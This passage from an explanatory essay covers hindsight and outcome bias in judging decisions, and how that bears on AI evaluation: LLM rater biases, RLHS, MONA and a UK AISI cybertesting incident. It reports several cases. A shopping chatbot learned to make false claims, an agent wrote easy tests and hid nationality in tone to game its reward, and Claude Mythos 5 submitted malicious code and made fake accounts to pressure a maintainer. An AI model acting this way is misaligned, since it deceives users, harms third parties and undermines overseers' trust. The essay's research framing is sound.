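Part of the exaggeration comes from how little the models' answers vary. When people rated the chairman's blame for the harm on a scale from 0 to 6, the typical spread of their answers was 1.32 points. The models' average spread was 0.30. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread, so a smaller spread gives a larger *d*. The flood at the strawberry farm raised people's blame by about 1.3 points, which gave a *d* of 0.70. If a model's ratings rose by the same 1.3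 points with a spread of 0.3, *d* would be above 4, and the model's bias would seem six times as large as people's.

Anyone replacing human raters with a model therefore has to check the averages and the spread separately. If the model's averages shift more than people's do, the model is more biased than people are. If only the spread is smaller, the model has the same bias but doesn't reproduce people's disagreement. In the chairman story, a minority of people didn't call the harm intentional, but three of the models always did.

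Models don't exaggerate every pattern in human judgments. Claude 2.1 distinguished less than people did between blame for the harm and praise for the help. However, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT models showed a stronger bias than humans when judging people's competence from their faces. The result held on a nine-point scale, so this exaggeration doesn't depend on forcing a choice between two options.

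There is little evidence on hindsight bias in newer models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models compared timelines of medical cases and changed their judgments depending on how the case ended. This is consistent with hindsight bias, although some of the change could be reasonable, as it can be for human judges.

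Models can also share people's views about who deserves blame. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans and language models "share a blame bias against driverless cars". A company that used a language model to review crashes, hoping to avoid its raters' dislike of machines, could end up with the same dislike and less disagreement to help it notice the problem.

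### Written principles

Developers can supplement ratings with written principles. Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 partly by having it criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles, then using the results for further training, a procedure Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. These principles can cover harms that raters overlook. For instance, a principle could require a model to consider what will happen to the person asking if it refuses to help.

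Lee and colleagues tested a small version of this idea without retraining. They asked eight models to state a general moral principle about each case before answering "yes" or "no". On average, the share of pairs in which a model chose inaction twice fell from 30.0% to 20.7%. Asking the models to think step by step instead reduced it to 14.0%.

Two other instructions backfired. Inaction rose to 40.4% when a model had to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, and to 56.7% when it had to imagine the opposite version of the case before its final answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has said "no", further reasoning tends to justify that answer.

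Averages also hide how unevenly the principles worked. In the small version of Llama 3.1, stating a principle first raised the rate of double inaction from 49.1% to 89.6%. In the large version, the rate fell from 11.0% to 1.4%, which a developer who counted only inaction would have recorded as a success. But the model also began to intervene both times much more often, and its share of consistent answers dropped from 84.4% to 79.2%.

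Consistency isn't enough either. A model that always favours the deer living is consistent, but so is one that always favours it dying, and the test can't show which is right. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that anyone who corrects a bias has to choose what to correct it towards. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and would hit only one if it turned. A car biased towards inaction will carry straight on, which they point out is no more neutral than turning.

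Removing a bias does require a moral choice, but some corrections are easier to justify than others. Lee and colleagues describe a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient. The right decision can't depend on whether the operation is already booked, unless cancelling it has drawbacks of its own. The developer still needs to estimate the operation's risks and benefits to decide which of the two answers to change.

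Developers sometimes rewrite their rules after public criticism, as Waymo did when its cars drove past school buses. Complaints about chatbots will also tend to concern harms that people can trace. Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 users a year for violent messages, and ten of them will attack someone. The company reports 100 users to the police, including five of the ten. After a shooting by someone it didn't report, it comes under pressure to report more people and changes its rule to report 10,000 users, including nine of the ten.

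Under the new rule, the company tells the police about four more attackers and about 9,896 more people who would have hurt nobody. The rule may still be better if the police can act on the reports and do little harm to the others. But victims' families know that the company stayed silent, while someone the police question by mistake may never find out who reported them. The company therefore can't judge from complaints how much harm those visits do, and it would have to investigate that before settling on the number.

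## Ways of judging the decision and not the outcome

A company assessing a rule for reporting users to the police needs a way to judge each decision that doesn't depend on which users later attacked someone. Giving raters an expert's estimate of the risk, or a second ending for comparison, reduces the effect of luck on blame but doesn't remove it. Developers, courts and accident investigators have other methods.

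### Asking about facts instead of fault

One option is to ask raters only for facts, such as whether a street was crowded, and let software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly if something broke the rule (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023).

Researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people judged each one in each of two conditions. In one condition, people saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if someone said yes to any of the three. In the other condition, people read the rule and said whether the picture or comment broke it.

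The factual questions led to more verdicts of violation, although the two methods should logically agree. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 37.8% of the meals, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly.

Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across questions. A rater who wrongly says yes to each feature 5% of the time will give at least one wrong yes in three questions about 14% of the time. But raters also said yes more often to 11 of the 12 individual features when they saw no rule, so this can't be the whole explanation. The gap also remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office.

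Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability *q* that a dog counts as large. Asked for the fact, the rater says yes if *q* is above 1/2. If wrongly finding a violation is *k* times as bad as missing one, the rater should find a violation only if

q > k / (k + 1).

With *k* at 2, the threshold rises to 2/3, and many close calls become acquittals.

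The researchers then trained models on each set of answers and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual answers found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding errors to 20 to 40% of the labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data.

A company that wants software to reproduce people's verdicts on other people should therefore ask raters for those verdicts. But the benefit of the doubt protects the accused, and a machine deciding how to act may need the opposite rule, taking precautions even when harm is unlikely. If a car's failure to slow down for a child is 100 times as bad as slowing down for a shadow, *k* is 1/100, and the car should slow down whenever the chance of a child is above about 1%. For such a rule, a designer can ask raters for facts and set the threshold openly.

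The experiment doesn't show whether factual questions remove the effect of a bad outcome. None of the pictures showed an accident, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that depended on a person's intentions. People answer "Could the driver have foreseen this?" differently once they know that someone died, even though it also sounds like a factual question.

### Rating advice after its consequences

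Another option is to change when raters judge. Raters usually score a chatbot's answer as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess how well the advice will work, and the answer itself can influence the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposes letting raters see the consequences before they rate the answer.

In the main test, a simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A language model then simulates what the customer finds out afterwards, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed. Only after this step, an evaluator played by the same language model picks the better of two such conversations, and the chatbot learns from these comparisons. The chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating, because that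 result depends on the product and not on what the chatbot says about it.

The researchers scored each purchase separately. A suitable product at the lowest available price scored 1, a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable product scored −1. A small Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. It had learned to make false claims, for instance that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight, its average rating was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18.

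Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before | Rating after | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
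| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Hindsight makes people judge the strawberry farmer unfairly, because the farmer hadn't known what the flood revealed, but it helps them judge the chatbot. The chatbot could see each product's features and the customer couldn't, so a disappointing television revealed something the chatbot already knew.

Sometimes the chatbot doesn't know the resolution either, because the listing doesn't mention it. If the chatbot tells the customer so, the customer may still buy the product, be disappointed and give a bad rating. Over many simulated purchases, good and bad luck average out, but only if ratings rise and fall in proportion to the actual benefit. If evaluators rate a bad purchase lower than it deserves, the chatbot will become too cautious.

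The method also doesn't capture missed opportunities. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Likewise, a parent whom a chatbot refers to a doctor might never learn that the chatbot could have given the right dose. Evaluators would also have to see what the other choice would have led to.

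### Rewarding a step before its result

Showing the evaluator the outcome is dangerous when an AI agent can influence how people measure it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns points when it passes those tests. The agent is also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough.

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points for writing tests, whether they are easy or thorough (the numbers are invented). Its program then passes all the easy tests, earning 1 point, or only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, so writing easy tests earns 1.9 points in total and writing thorough ones earns 1.5. The agent therefore learns to write easy tests, and its score rises as its programs get worse.

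MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this incentive by training each step only on its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later, and the overseer must not base it on what happened next. In the example, both kinds of test now earn 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier. An overseer who notices that thorough tests are more useful can give them higher approval.

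The experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Agents trained in the ordinary way got higher recorded scores, but MONA agents wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent hardly ever mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the difference in tone to make its decision. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

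Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval depend on an outcome. A separate, fixed model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and that model's score served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone.

The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Judging actions before their outcomes are known also removes only the effect of luck, so omission bias and the preference for customary actions remain.

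Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, because developers could still detect and fix most such tricks. They also point out that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in a single answer, the kind of problem hindsight ratings address. But they expect foresight, combined with other ways of catching flattery, to be safer for systems with superhuman abilities.

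Which method to use depends on whether the agent can tamper with the evidence. A shopping chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so later facts are a good check on its advice. An agent that writes its own tests or keeps its own records can make a bad result look good, so an overseer should judge its steps before it takes them. That works only if the steps are small enough for the overseer to understand.

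### Answering for how a decision was made

Organisations can likewise hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for its result (outcome accountability). In a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear if they know what that is.

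*Do the Right Thing* found that, in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability could lead the staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

Judging results can work better than judging the process. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods shared knowledge more effectively, and accountability for both improved accuracy compared with accountability for methods alone. Forecasters make many predictions that researchers can score, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but a company director who makes one large acquisition doesn't have a series of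 results to average.

American company law protects directors from being judged on a single result. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and honestly believed they were serving the company. When shareholders sue over a failed investment, the court won't consider whether it was wise unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally.

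A good result doesn't excuse a bad process either. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for failing to inform themselves before agreeing to sell their company, even though the price was far above its market price. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation.

The rule doesn't fully remove hindsight, since a judge who knows that a company collapsed may decide that its directors should have asked for more information. It also gives directors a reason to collect paperwork. After the Delaware ruling, boards increasingly paid investment banks for written opinions that a price was fair. These opinions can improve a decision, but they can also do no more than protect the directors who made it.

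A similar presumption for AI developers would be harder to defend. Shareholders choose to invest and can spread their money across companies, but a pedestrian never agreed to share a car maker's risks. A developer could still adopt the requirement to record, before anyone knows the result, what it knew, which options it considered and why it chose one.

### Finding causes without assigning fault

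People who expect blame have a reason to hide what happened, so aviation separates the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents as well as the Santa Monica crash, doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps the agency's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. NHTSA, by contrast, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

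Investigators who don't need to find a culprit can list every cause that someone could change. In the Santa Monica case, these might include the car's speed, the stopped vehicles that hid the child and the place where the 15-mph zone ended. A court deciding who should pay may have no reason to consider whether the zone should end somewhere else.

Confidential reporting extends this approach to cases in which nobody was hurt. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others in aviation, and removed the names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The reports include cases that complaints and lawsuits leave out, like Su's, in which a risk caused no harm. But they can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody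 knows how many people didn't report one. Some people also escape a penalty they deserved.

With AI systems, the people who need this protection are mostly engineers and testers. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Those conditions contributed to the incident whether or not the models were at fault, and the institute could change them at once.

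Companies can also search for incidents that nobody has reported. After Claude models acted on the real internet in four other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No airline has such a complete record of what its pilots were doing, but a search like this can still miss anything its designers didn't think to look for.

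### Running the same decision again

A developer can give a model the same situation as many times as the budget allows and count how often its decision ends badly, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient to find this out.

The AISI incident shows why this is useful. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and did no real-world harm, so anyone judging only by the outcome would have had no objection.

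The institute had already run the exercise many times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Someone who examined one run at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. Even with 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 11% to 35%.

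Rare harms need far more runs. If none of *n* runs ends in harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n.

To show that a car injures a child on fewer than 1 in 100,000 trips past a school, a company would need about 300,000 trips without an injury. It could make that many trips only in a simulation, and the result would be only as accurate as the simulation's model of how children behave.

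Rerunning a decision can also show what it depends on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident as a simulation. They compared Mythos 5 with other models, and its actions during the exercise with its answers to questions about the exercise's limits. In the replays, as in the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

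The researchers also told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and UK AISI reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The result bears on the excuse of an honest mistake, which people in Los Angeles largely accepted and people on Yasawa didn't. If the model had attacked only because it wrongly believed that nobody real was involved, correcting the belief should have made it attack less. A court can't run this test on a human defendant, so it has to guess what the defendant would have done had they known the truth.

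The test isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed what it was told. In the replays, any disbelief would have been correct, since the people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, partly because the model's reasons were so poor. Those reasons also limit process accountability for machines, because a reviewer who read only the model's explanation might conclude that it had checked whether anyone could get hurt.

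Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness reduces attacks, the overall attack rate could be much lower than the rate when a model doesn't recognise the test. For example, if a model attacks in 2% of replays, but recognises the test in 80% of them and never attacks in those, all its attacks come from the other 20%, where its attack rate is 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%.

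### Deciding what to count

Before anyone can measure a rate of harm, someone has to decide what counts as harm. The institute counted attempted attacks, although none did any damage. Liang and colleagues gave a score of zero to buying nothing, even when a suitable product was available. In the loan experiment, the agent that used nationality made more "correct" decisions, and this counted as a failure only because the researchers thought lenders shouldn't use nationality.

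Comparing different harms also requires weighting them by how bad they are. Suppose one version of an office assistant leaks a customer's email address in 10 of every 1,000 runs, and another deletes a customer's files in 1 of every 1,000. The second version does less expected harm only if losing the files is less than ten times as bad as the leak. Running each version a million times would make the estimates of the two rates more precise, but the company would still have to judge how many leaked addresses are as bad as one customer's lost files.
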